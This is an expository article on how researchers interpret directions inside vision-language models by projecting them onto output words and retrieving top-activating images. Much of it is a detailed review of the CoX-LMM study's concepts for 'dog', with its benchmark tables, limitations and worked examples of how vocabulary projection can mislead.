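# Giving Meaning to Directions Inside a Model with Output Words and Top-Activating Images

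## Learned directions and two ways to give them a meaning

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. To produce an output, a network turns its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long. Much interpretability research assumes that certain directions in this vector space represent concepts. For example, a network's vectors may point further along one direction when a photograph contains a dog. But a direction is also just a list of numbers, so someone has to work out what it represents.

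Researchers commonly interpret a direction in two ways. One is to multiply it by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, then list the words with the highest scores. The other is to run many images or texts through the model and collect those in which the direction is most strongly present. Both methods take little compute, and researchers can apply both to the same direction in models that take images and produce text.

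### From an image to a word

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Some papers call it a large multimodal model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two, usually a small network called a connector.

The visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch. A 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The encoder then uses self-attention to update each vector with a weighted sum computed from the others, so the vector for a patch of fur comes to contain information about the animal around it.

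These vectors have the wrong format for a language model, which starts from a table holding one vector, or embedding, for each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The connector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length as the embeddings. In LLaVA, the model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the connector is a single matrix $W$:

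$$H_v = W Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the resulting visual tokens, which take their place in the input sequence beside the text. Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. Then they kept the encoder frozen and trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. Other developers stop after the first stage. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, note that a few million trained parameters in the connector can be enough to make a frozen language model usable on images. That is some reason to expect that words can describe what such a model computes about a picture, since the layers doing the computing learned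 from text alone.

Many current models keep this design. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, GLM4.5 and Molmo among those that follow LLaVA, with a small multi-layer network as the connector. In ZAYA1-VL-8B, the connector also merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one visual token, which cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. Such models produce only text. Developers leave visual tokens out of the training loss, so the model never learns to predict them, and the vocabulary has no entries for them.

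Some models depart from this plan. Some experimental "native" models have no separate encoder. Qwen3-VL takes visual tokens at the input but also adds features from the middle of the encoder to the outputs of the first three language-model layers, a design from an earlier model called DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the altered version in either at the input or at the later layers, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of the answers changed when the edit went in at the input, and none changed when it went in later. In the original DeepStack, 5% changed with the edit at the input and 63% with the later edit. For simple colour questions, then, Qwen3-VL relies mostly on the input tokens, while DeepStack makes very little use of them.

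### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

Inside the language model, every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to it. For position $p$ and layer $l$, Parekh and colleagues write

$$h^{p}_{(l+1)} = h^{p}_{(l)} + a^{p}_{(l)} + m^{p}_{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. They credit this view of the transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues and their *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Attention normally takes in the current position and all earlier ones. The visual tokens usually stand before the text that the model generates, so information about the image can reach the positions where words come out. By the time a captioning model is about to write "dog", the vector at that position may also carry the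 dog's surroundings or what it is doing, and Parekh and colleagues looked for concepts in exactly these vectors.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with this normalised vector. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token appended to the sequence.

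### How researchers find a direction

Here, a direction is a vector $u$ in the model's activation space that may represent a single concept. Its activation $v(X)$ measures how strongly the direction is present in the model's response to an input $X$.

The simplest candidate is a single neuron in a feed-forward network. Its input weights determine how active it becomes on a given residual-stream vector, and its output weights form the direction it adds to the stream in proportion to that activity. Neurons make poor concepts, however, because many are polysemantic. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many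 neurons and letting the directions overlap slightly.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream don't help much either. In theory, they should have no special significance. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates do stand out in practice, but provisionally attribute this to the Adam optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. A coordinate that stands out for that reason need not correspond to any concept.

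Dictionary learning looks for better candidates in the data. A researcher records the model's vectors for $M$ inputs, stacks them as the columns of a matrix $Z$, and searches for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it, $Z \approx UV$. The $K$ columns of $U$ are the directions, or concept vectors. Each column of $V$ gives the recipe for one input: how much of each direction to add up to recover its vector. What comes out depends on the constraints. Principal component analysis makes the directions orthogonal to one another, while K-means clustering allows each input only one. Parekh and colleagues use a variant called Semi-NMF, which minimises

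$$\|Z - UV\|_F^2 + \lambda \|V\|_1 \quad \text{with } V \ge 0 \text{ and } \|u_k\|_2 \le 1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second favours combinations of few directions. For a new image, they hold $U$ fixed and solve the same problem for that image's vector alone. A direction's activation therefore depends partly on which others are in the dictionary, because when two directions are similar, using one reduces the need for the other.

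A sparse autoencoder does this on a larger scale. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns a vector $z$ into activations $h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z W_{enc} + b_{enc})$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector as $\hat z = h(z) W_{dec} + b_{dec}$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training again combines reconstruction error with a penalty on the activations. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is a concept vector. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many concept vectors as the model's vectors have entries. For vectors of length 4,096, that is 65,536 to 524,288 directions in a single layer, too many to study one by one.

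These directions have no names, because the objective includes reconstruction error and sparsity but no labels. Even the numbering of the directions is arbitrary, since shuffling the columns of $U$ and the rows of $V$ together doesn't change the result. An older method starts with a named concept. To obtain a concept activation vector, as Parekh and colleagues describe it, a researcher collects examples of the concept and then finds the direction that separates them from random examples. This method can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

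### Words from one side, examples from the other

Text grounding attaches words to a direction by vocabulary projection. It treats $u$ as though it were a final hidden vector and keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores:

$$T(u) = \text{top-}k \text{ entries of } W_U u$$

Visual grounding ranks the images in a dataset by activation and keeps the first $N$:

$$X_{top}(u) = \text{the } N \text{ inputs } X \text{ with the largest } |v(X)|$$

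The same ranking works on texts, in which case the top-activating examples are passages.

The word list looks towards the model's output. If one adds $\alpha$ times the direction to the final vector $h$, then, leaving normalisation aside,

$$W_U(h + \alpha u) = W_U h + \alpha W_U u$$

so the entries of $W_U u$ are the amounts, per unit of $\alpha$, by which the direction raises or lowers each token's logit. This holds at the end of the network. For a direction taken from an earlier layer the list is an approximation that can fail, since the layers in between may transform the direction before it reaches $W_U$. The examples look towards the input: they are cases in which the model's processing produced the direction. Shu and colleagues sort explanations of sparse-autoencoder features along the same line, into output-based and input-based ones.

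The lists of top-activating images and output words can differ without either being wrong. For example, a direction might be active on photographs of laid tables and raise the scores of "dinner" and "lunch". The photographs show when the direction is active and the words show how it affects the next token, so a label such as "tableware" would fit only the photographs. In a sparse autoencoder, the lists also depend on different parameters, because the encoder's weights determine the activations, and therefore which images are chosen, while the word list comes from the decoder's row. The same is true of a neuron's input and output weights.

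The sign of $u$ can also make the word and image lists disagree. In principal component analysis, the sign is arbitrary because reversing both $u$ and its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Reversing them also reverses the word ranking but not the image ranking, which uses absolute values and may mix images from both ends of the axis. Semi-NMF avoids the problem by allowing only non-negative activations.

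Vocabulary projection needs only the direction and $W_U$. It is meaningful only for vectors in the language model's own space, so it cannot produce a word list for a direction inside the visual encoder. Ranking by activation works at any point in the network, but it requires a dataset and cannot provide examples of a concept missing from that dataset.

### Origins

Ranking inputs by activation is the older practice. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a network that classified photographs. For a sample of its feature maps (grids of activations from one learned filter), they showed the nine strongest activations in a validation set and the image patches that caused them. They cite earlier displays of this kind by Donahue and colleagues (2013), and they added a method for projecting each activation back to pixels to show which part of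 the patch mattered. The nine patches for one feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, and someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked at the objects in the foreground. Only the projections showed that the filter responded to the grass in the background.

Vocabulary projection became popular through the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens multiplies the hidden states of intermediate layers by the unembedding matrix to get a next-token prediction from each. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) builds on this method, but reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. Researchers have since applied the same multiplication to the output weights of neurons and to directions from sparse autoencoders, which,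 unlike hidden states, do not depend on a particular input.

### Kinds of evidence

Zhang and colleagues class both vocabulary projection and ranking by activation strength as correlational, and recommend such methods for forming hypotheses. Testing those hypotheses takes other methods. A case study of a single word can show that a direction with sensible words and matching images exists, but finding out how common such directions are requires a survey of many directions. Ratings by people or a judge model measure how well a description fits the examples shown, but a description can fit those and still miss what the direction does inside the model. To check this, a researcher has to add or remove the direction while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the description predicts. Controls with random directions, other datasets or altered models test whether an equally convincing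 list would have turned up anyway.

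## Twenty concepts for the word "dog" in a captioning model

At NeurIPS 2024, Parekh and colleagues presented CoX-LMM (concept explainability in large multimodal models), a method that attaches both words and images to each concept vector. It works on one word at a time. A researcher collects the vectors from which the model predicts that word in its captions, breaks them down into twenty directions, and gives each direction a word list and a set of photographs. Parekh and colleagues applied the method to 38 single-token nouns and a few longer terms, and they describe "dog" most fully.

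### From captions to concept vectors

Most of the experiments use DePALM, a captioning model made up of CLIP's image encoder, the language model OPT-6.7B, and a connector that compresses each image into ten visual tokens. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder and the language model stayed frozen while the connector was trained. The photographs come from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with about 120,000 training images and five captions per image.

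The researchers had the model caption these photographs and kept those where both the model's caption and the reference caption contained "dog". This left 3,693 photographs for training, and the same rule gave 161 for testing. Requiring the word in the reference caption removes photographs where the model's caption mentions a dog that isn't there.

They took one vector of 4,096 numbers from each photograph. It is the residual stream at layer 31, the last layer before the unembedding matrix, at the first position where the model predicts "dog". At that position, the model has processed the visual tokens and any words it has already written, perhaps "a black", but "dog" is not yet part of the sequence.

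Parekh and colleagues split these vectors into concepts using Semi-NMF (semi-non-negative matrix factorisation), minimising the objective given earlier with $K=20$ and $\lambda=1$. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation is known for interpretable results because it describes each example as a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted. But it requires every number in the data to be zero or more, and residual-stream vectors contain negative numbers. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the data and the concept vectors, but not in the activations. Without the limit on the length of the concept vectors, the optimiser could reduce the sparsity penalty by making the activations very small and the concept vectors very long.

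Parekh and colleagues used twenty concepts because that was generally the smallest dictionary size that cut the reconstruction error by at least half compared with having no dictionary. Up to half of the vectors' content, measured by squared length, may therefore lie outside the twenty concepts. They also tried 10, 30 and 50 concepts, and the match between words and images changed little. Larger dictionaries had less repetition between word lists, but they leave the user with more concepts to look through.

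For each concept, they retrieved the five top-activating training photographs and took the fifteen highest-scoring tokens from vocabulary projection. They then kept only English words of at least three characters, excluding stop words such as "the". With DePALM, the whole procedure took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a word with about 3,000 images.

### What the directions seem to represent

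One of the twenty concepts separates hot dogs from dogs. Hot dogs are included because the selection rule requires only the token "dog", which is also in "hot dog". Other concepts correspond to black dogs, brown dogs, long-haired dogs, small or puppy-like dogs, dogs running or playing, and a dog together with a cat. The images and words for another concept suggest a herd. Several concepts can be active at once. For one test photograph, the three most active were long hair, small or puppy-like, and black and white colouring.

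A direction can seem more consistent than it is when judged from only five photographs and a few words, so Parekh and colleagues checked four of the concepts on more images. They labelled 160 test photographs by hand as showing a hot dog, a black dog, a brown or orange dog, or a bulldog. They counted a concept as active on a photograph if its activation was more than half of its maximum on the test set, then calculated the share of photographs with the concept active that showed the labelled thing.

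| Concept | Share of active photographs that fit the label |
|---|---|
| Hot dog | 100% |
| Black dog | 93.3% |
| Brown or orange dog | 76% |
| Bulldog | 50% |

The bulldog direction was also active on toy dogs. Its five top-activating photographs included some toys, so a careful reader could have noticed the mixture. The brown-dog direction was sometimes active on dark-coloured dogs, which nothing in its images or words had suggested. The authors suspect that distinct, prominent concepts get their own direction and that rarer ones are more likely to share one.

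They call the check preliminary, and it is narrow. They already knew that the four concepts were in the dictionary. The percentages measure how often a direction is right when it is active, not how many black dogs the black-dog direction misses. The percentages are also hard to judge without knowing how common each kind of dog is in the test set. For example, 76% would be much less impressive if most of the dogs were brown. Still, this is the only part of the study in which a person compared a concept's activations with labels for that concept, and the result is encouraging for two of the four.

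### Scoring a word list against a photograph

Parekh and colleagues used automatic measures for a larger test. They computed the activations of all twenty concepts on each test photograph, picked the most active concept, and measured how well its word list fitted the photograph. They used only one concept per image because two of the methods they compared assign each image to a single concept.

Their main measure was CLIPScore, a way of rating captions without human-written captions for comparison. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it from the vectors that CLIP assigns to a caption, $c$, and to an image, $v$:

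$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point the same way. Hessel and colleagues generally observed cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. On one set of 17,000 expert ratings, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the experts, compared with 0.449 for SPICE, a measure that does use reference captions. In another test, Hessel and colleagues paired a correct caption with a copy in which one noun phrase was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

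These tests used sentences as captions. Parekh and colleagues gave CLIP up to ten words separated by commas, so the correlations with human ratings may not hold for their input.

The second measure, BERTScore, compares one text with another. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a language model to give each token a vector that depends on its context. Each token in one text is then paired with the most similar token in the other. For a reference text with token vectors $x_i$ and a candidate with token vectors $\hat x_j$, all scaled to length 1,

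$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max_j x_i^{\top}\hat x_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_j\max_i x_i^{\top}\hat x_j,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is high when the candidate covers what is in the reference, and precision, $P$, is high when the candidate contains little else. Parekh and colleagues report $F_1$, using the photograph's human-written captions as references.

Comma-separated words gave unreliable BERTScores, so another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, wrote three phrases containing the words, and the best match between any phrase and any caption was kept. BERTScore is the weaker evidence here because LLaMA's phrases bring in material that is not in the concept. Given the words "brown, black, large, fluffy, cat", for instance, LLaMA added a couch for the cat to sleep on.

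A third measure tests whether the concepts differ from one another. If $T_k$ is the word list of concept $k$, its overlap with the rest of the dictionary is

$$\text{Overlap}(u_k)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\ne k}\frac{|T_l\cap T_k|}{|T_k|}$$

and the overlap of the dictionary is the average over all $K$ concepts. A value of 0.5 means that, on average, half of the words in one list also appear in any other.

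### How Semi-NMF compared with simpler methods

Parekh and colleagues compared Semi-NMF with two other ways of building the dictionary, principal component analysis (PCA) and K-means clustering. They also tested a simpler method, called Simple, which skips decomposition, uses the longest vectors in the data as the dictionary, and matches each new image to the nearest one.

Two controls show what to expect when the words have little to do with the image. One keeps the Semi-NMF concepts but swaps their words for random ones that pass the same filter. The other runs the whole procedure on images of pure noise. The human-written captions serve as a practical ceiling. The results for "dog" were:

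| Method | CLIPScore | BERTScore | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.201 | – |
| Noise images | 0.425 | 0.306 | – |
| Simple | 0.546 | 0.346 | 0.371 |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.353 | 0.004 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.398 | 0.501 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.405 | 0.086 |
| True captions | 0.783 | 0.511 | – |

Semi-NMF scores best of the four methods on both measures of fit. Its CLIPScore is about a third of the way from the score for random words to the score for true captions. It could hardly match the score for true captions, since a caption describes a whole scene and each concept is supposed to capture one aspect.

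The two controls make the size of this effect harder to interpret. Random words have a CLIPScore 0.094 higher than the words from noise images, which is slightly more than Semi-NMF's lead of 0.091 over random words. On BERTScore, the words from noise images score higher than random words. Neither control has any real connection to the photograph, so CLIPScore can evidently change by about 0.1 for reasons unrelated to finding the right concept.

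"Dog" is also a favourable example. These are the CLIPScores for the other seven nouns that Parekh and colleagues report individually, followed by the average for 30 more:

| Word | Random words | Noise images | Simple | PCA | K-means | Semi-NMF | True captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.425 | 0.667 | 0.509 | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.736 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.410 | 0.642 | 0.554 | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.727 |
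| Cat | 0.539 | 0.461 | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.798 |
| Baby | 0.532 | 0.471 | 0.631 | 0.575 | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.811 |
| Car | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.605 | 0.547 | 0.602 | 0.614 | 0.766 |
| Cake | 0.488 | 0.473 | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.772 |
| Bear | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.651 | 0.564 | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.798 |
| 30 other nouns | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.763 |

Of the eight individual words, including "dog", K-means scores highest on four, Semi-NMF on three and Simple on one. Semi-NMF scores 0.064 higher than Simple for "dog". Averaged over the 30 other nouns, its lead is only 0.005, and K-means scores slightly higher than both.

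The paper's significance tests are consistent with this. On CLIPScore, Semi-NMF and K-means differ significantly for only two of the eight words: Semi-NMF is better for "cat" and K-means for "cake". Semi-NMF is significantly better than Simple for "dog" and "cat" and significantly worse for "bus". On BERTScore, Simple is significantly better than Semi-NMF for "baby", "car" and "cake". On both measures, Semi-NMF is significantly better than random words for all eight.

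Semi-NMF does give its concepts more varied words than K-means or Simple. Its overlap ranges from 0.086 to 0.203 across the eight nouns, against 0.322 to 0.502 for K-means and 0.246 to 0.645 for Simple. This is probably because K-means and Simple use whole vectors or averages of whole vectors, so each dictionary entry contains everything the "dog" vectors have in common and the same words recur. Semi-NMF can put the common part in a few concepts and the differences in others. PCA has almost no overlap, but its words fit the photographs worse than Semi-NMF's for all eight nouns. Parekh and colleagues prefer Semi-NMF because it does reasonably well on both fit and variety, and the figures support that more modest claim.

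Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) went back to K-means in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, the group's follow-up on how fine-tuning changes a model's concepts. They chose it because it is simple and because cluster centres are easy to add and subtract, which they needed to do to steer the model.

### Other models, other encoders and earlier layers

DePALM is a small research model, so Parekh and colleagues repeated the analysis on LLaVA-v1.5, whose developers had also trained the language model on images. Semi-NMF again did better than random words, with a CLIPScore of 0.595 against 0.537 for "dog", and again had much lower overlap than Simple or K-means. Its fit was no better than Simple's overall. Semi-NMF had a higher CLIPScore than Simple for "dog" and "train" but a lower one for "bus" and "cat", and it had a lower BERTScore for every word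 except "cat".

LLaVA also allows a check that DePALM doesn't, because each of its 576 visual tokens belongs to one patch of the image, while DePALM's ten no longer correspond to particular places. Parekh and colleagues took the dot product of a concept vector with the layer-31 vector at each of LLaVA's 576 positions and laid the results over the photograph as a heat map. A user can then see which part of the picture goes with the concept instead of guessing what five photographs have in common. Parekh and colleagues show only a few of these maps.

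Another worry is that the CLIPScores might be high for reasons unrelated to the concepts, because CLIPScore relies on a CLIP model and DePALM's image encoder is also one. To test this, the researchers used two versions of DePALM with different encoders, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to fill in hidden parts of images. For "dog", the CLIPScores were 0.611 and 0.602, compared with 0.610 for the original. The largest drop for any of the four words they tried was about 0.03, for "train". Many of the concepts were similar too. These results largely remove the worry about the encoder. They also suggest that much of the structure comes from the language model, which was the same in all three versions.

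The choice of layer matters much more. Parekh and colleagues built dictionaries for "dog" and "cat" at every layer of DePALM's language model and measured the CLIPScore between each concept's words and its top-activating photographs. In early layers, the words fitted the photographs no better than random words. The scores began to rise noticeably only around layers 20 to 25 of 32.

Even in earlier layers, different concepts had clearly different sets of top-activating images. The model had apparently begun to separate kinds of dog before vocabulary projection, because of how it works, could express the difference in words. Someone relying only on the words would have wrongly concluded that these layers contained no such concepts.

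### What the selection of images builds in

Parekh and colleagues built the "dog" dictionary from 3,693 images chosen because they show a dog or, in some cases, a hot dog. The top-activating examples come from the same images, so they would show dogs whether or not the method worked. The evidence for the method is in finer distinctions, such as between black and brown dogs.

The selection also limits what those distinctions can mean. A direction labelled "black dog" might represent black dogs, black animals or the colour black, and all three would retrieve the same five photographs from a collection of dogs. Telling them apart would require measuring the direction's activation on black cats and black cars. The method as described can't do this directly, because it defines activations only for images where the model predicts the chosen word.

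The test scores have a similar problem. All the test photographs also contain dogs, so a list that includes the word "dog" should fit any of them better than a list of random words. CLIPScore is sensitive to single nouns, as the test with "bicycle" and "motorcycle" showed, so part of Semi-NMF's lead over random words could come from "dog" and related words such as "puppy", regardless of which concept was most active.

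The overlap figures are consistent with this. If each list had twelve words and every list contained "dog", that shared word alone would produce an overlap of 0.083, close to the measured 0.086. The results for PCA are also consistent with it. PCA's overlap of 0.004 means that the chosen word can appear in only a few of its lists, and its CLIPScores for "bus" and "cat" are only 0.002 above those for random words. The PCA evidence is suggestive at best, since its lists may score low because they are poor in other respects.

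Scoring each test photograph against the word "dog" alone, and against the word list of a different dog concept chosen at random, would help to settle the matter, but the baselines include neither comparison. The closest baseline is Simple, which decodes whole "dog" vectors and so produces words related to dogs in general. Semi-NMF clearly beats Simple for "dog" and "cat", though not for most other words, which suggests that its concepts for these two words add some information about the particular animal.

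By the time the model predicts "dog", it may already have written "a black" or "a hot". The vector at that position can draw on those words as well as on the visual tokens, so the "black dog" direction might partly reflect the previous word of the caption. Although the model presumably chose that word because of the image, a direction that represents the previous word being "black" is different from one that represents a black dog.

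Parekh and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is relevant here, though it had another purpose. They applied the same method to the visual tokens, which come before the caption and cannot receive information from it. They kept the 1,752 images in which the final vector at one of the visual positions decoded to "dog". Of the twelve concepts they show, six resembled concepts they had found at the text positions. At least some of the distinctions must therefore be present before the model writes anything. However, they compared the concepts by eye and did not score the similarity.

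### The word filter and the sign of a component

Filtering makes word lists readable, but it also removes evidence of how well the projection worked. Suppose a direction's top fifteen tokens are "black", "dark", "fur" and twelve punctuation marks, fragments and foreign words. A reader who sees only the first three will think the direction has a clear meaning, but may well conclude from the full list that the projection has mostly failed. The random-words control passes through the same filter, so the comparison between scores is fair in this respect, but a filtered list doesn't show how many tokens were removed.

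Khayatan and colleagues filter further when they display concepts for the word "bus". They show only words that occur in fewer than five concepts, which removes "bus" and "vehicle" from the lists. This sensibly brings out the differences between concepts, and it also confirms that the chosen word and its near-synonyms can dominate the unfiltered lists, at least with K-means. The filtered lists still include the fragments "ism", "ing" and "ist", which are long enough to pass a three-character minimum.

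PCA's poor results may come partly from the sign problem described earlier. Ranking images by absolute activation can retrieve them from the negative end of a component, while the words always come from the positive end. If a component ran from black dogs at the positive end to white dogs at the negative end, the method could pair photographs of white dogs with the word "black". The same mismatch could affect the test scores, since the most active concept for a test image is also chosen by absolute activation.

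This is an inference from the published formulas. The released code may correct the sign, so anyone relying on the comparison with PCA should check the code. A simple fix would be to keep separate image lists for the two ends of each component and read the words for the negative end from $-u_k$. K-means and Semi-NMF avoid the problem because they have no negative activations.

PCA may also be at a disadvantage because its version in scikit-learn, the library that Parekh and colleagues used, subtracts the average vector from the data before it looks for directions. The average of 3,693 vectors that all lead to the word "dog" probably contains much of what makes the model write "dog". PCA's components then describe departures from that average, which would help explain why their word lists share so little. Parekh and colleagues attribute the low overlap to PCA's directions being orthogonal,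 and both explanations could be true.

### Limitations the authors give

Parekh and colleagues list several limitations. Each dictionary covers one word, so the method doesn't show whether the "black" in black dogs and the "black" in black cats are the same direction. They studied mainly captioning models and expect, but have not confirmed, that the approach works for other kinds of multimodal model. They chose the simplest ways to ground concepts in images and words, and suggest locating concepts within images and replacing plain vocabulary projection with a method such as the tuned lens. They also describe CLIPScore and BERTScore as imperfect, because flaws in the models that compute the scores affect the results.

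They wanted the method to describe what the vectors contain and did not try to show which concepts cause the model to write a particular word. They say that would require combining the dictionary with a way of estimating each concept's importance.

Khayatan and colleagues use vectors from one word, but they note that one can pool vectors from many words instead. Semi-NMF can also be used without images and outside the residual stream. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) applied it to feed-forward neuron activations in language models, then again to the resulting features. Fine-grained features, such as those for JavaScript and Python, combined into broader ones, such as programming in general. Related features, such as those for different weekdays, shared a core group of neurons and differed in a few others.

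## What multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix shows

At the end of the network, $W_U u$ gives a direction's effect on every logit, but for a direction added at an earlier layer it gives only part of the effect. The residual stream is a running sum, so if a layer adds $\alpha u$, this term is still part of the sum at the end. Leaving normalisation aside for now, its direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is $\alpha\,(w_t \cdot u)$, where $w_t$ is the token's row in $W_U$. Zhang and colleagues say this additive structure is why researchers can split a prediction into contributions from a model's components.

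Later layers also take the stream as input, so their updates change when $u$ is present. $W_U u$ leaves out these changes, which can strengthen the direct contribution, cancel it or raise the logits of quite different words.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the direction is $u = (1,0)$. Suppose also that the later layers respond to $u$ by adding $(-1,1)$, so the unembedding matrix receives $(0,1)$.

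| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Direct contribution | Contribution through later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| black | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| the | (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| truck | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The word list for $u$ starts with "dog" and "black", but adding $u$ to the stream raises "the" the most and leaves "dog" unchanged. Both columns of scores are correct, but they measure different things. Predicting how $u$ changes the model's output requires the total.

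The same mismatch can make a meaningful direction look meaningless. Suppose the later layers give every direction the same quarter turn. They turn $(0,1)$ into $(-1,0)$, which scores −2, −1.5, −1 and 1, so the full effect of $(0,1)$ is to favour "truck". But plain vocabulary projection of $(0,1)$ ranks "the" first, so a researcher might well discard the direction as uninformative.

Late layers usually decode better because fewer updates remain to change the direction. If the remaining layers add only $(-0.1, 0.1)$, then $u$ becomes $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the scores are 1.8, 1.45, 1.2 and −0.8, in the same order as the direct contributions. This fits Parekh and colleagues' finding that words from early layers of DePALM matched the photographs no better than random words.

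### Normalisation, row length and sign

Before the unembedding matrix, the model normalises its final vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a common form of this step, RMS normalisation, as

$$N(z) = \frac{\Gamma z}{r(z)}$$

where $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix holding one learned multiplier, or gain, per coordinate. Dividing by $r(z)$ changes every logit by the same factor and cannot change their order. The gains can. The ranking that matches the model's own output step is therefore that of $W_U \Gamma u$, not $W_U u$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) handles this by multiplying the linear parts of the normalisation into the unembedding matrix beforehand.

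The gains can reverse the order of a list. In the toy vocabulary, $u = (1, 0.2)$ gives scores of 2 for "dog", 1.7 for "black" and 1.6 for "the". With gains of 0.5 and 2, the direction becomes $(0.5, 0.4)$, and the scores become 1 for "dog", 1.15 for "black" and 1.7 for "the".

The division does matter for the size of the effect. Adding $u$ usually changes the length of the final vector, which rescales every logit that was already there. For a small addition to a final vector $h$, the logit of token $t$ changes per unit of $\alpha$ by

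$$\frac{w_t \cdot \Gamma u}{r(h)} - \text{logit}_t \, \frac{h \cdot u}{\|h\|^2}$$

The second term is close to zero when $u$ is nearly perpendicular to $h$. When $u$ and $h$ point the same way, the second term offsets part of the gain for tokens that already have high logits.

Row length also affects the score, because a dot product grows with the length of both vectors. If the row for "the" were three times as long, $(3, 9)$, it would score 3 on $u = (1,0)$ and beat "dog", although its direction would be no closer to $u$. Real vocabularies contain "glitch tokens", which appeared so rarely in training that their vectors are poorly trained and have extreme lengths. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) exclude known glitch tokens because their method searches for directions with a few very high scores, and it would otherwise favor directions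 that score highly on these tokens, whatever the neuron did.

Token frequency is not in the formula, but it can affect the scores through the rows of the unembedding matrix. If the rows of common tokens share a component, any direction that contains some of it raises the scores of all those tokens. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a related problem at image positions, where the language model's prior over words biases the logit lens. It is less clear how much of such bias is due to frequency alone. An easy precaution is to project many unrelated directions and distrust any token that ranks near the top for most of them.

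Reversing $u$ reverses the whole ranking, so $(-1, 0)$ puts "truck" first. When a direction's activation is never negative, the top of the list contains the tokens it promotes most and the bottom those it suppresses most, and both can be informative. But in many current models, feed-forward layers are gated, and a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. One set of input weights mainly controls whether the neuron is active, and another determines the sign of its activation. The same output vector can then promote "dog" on one input and "truck" on another, so Avrahamy and colleagues write two descriptions of each neuron, one for each sign.

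### The tuned lens

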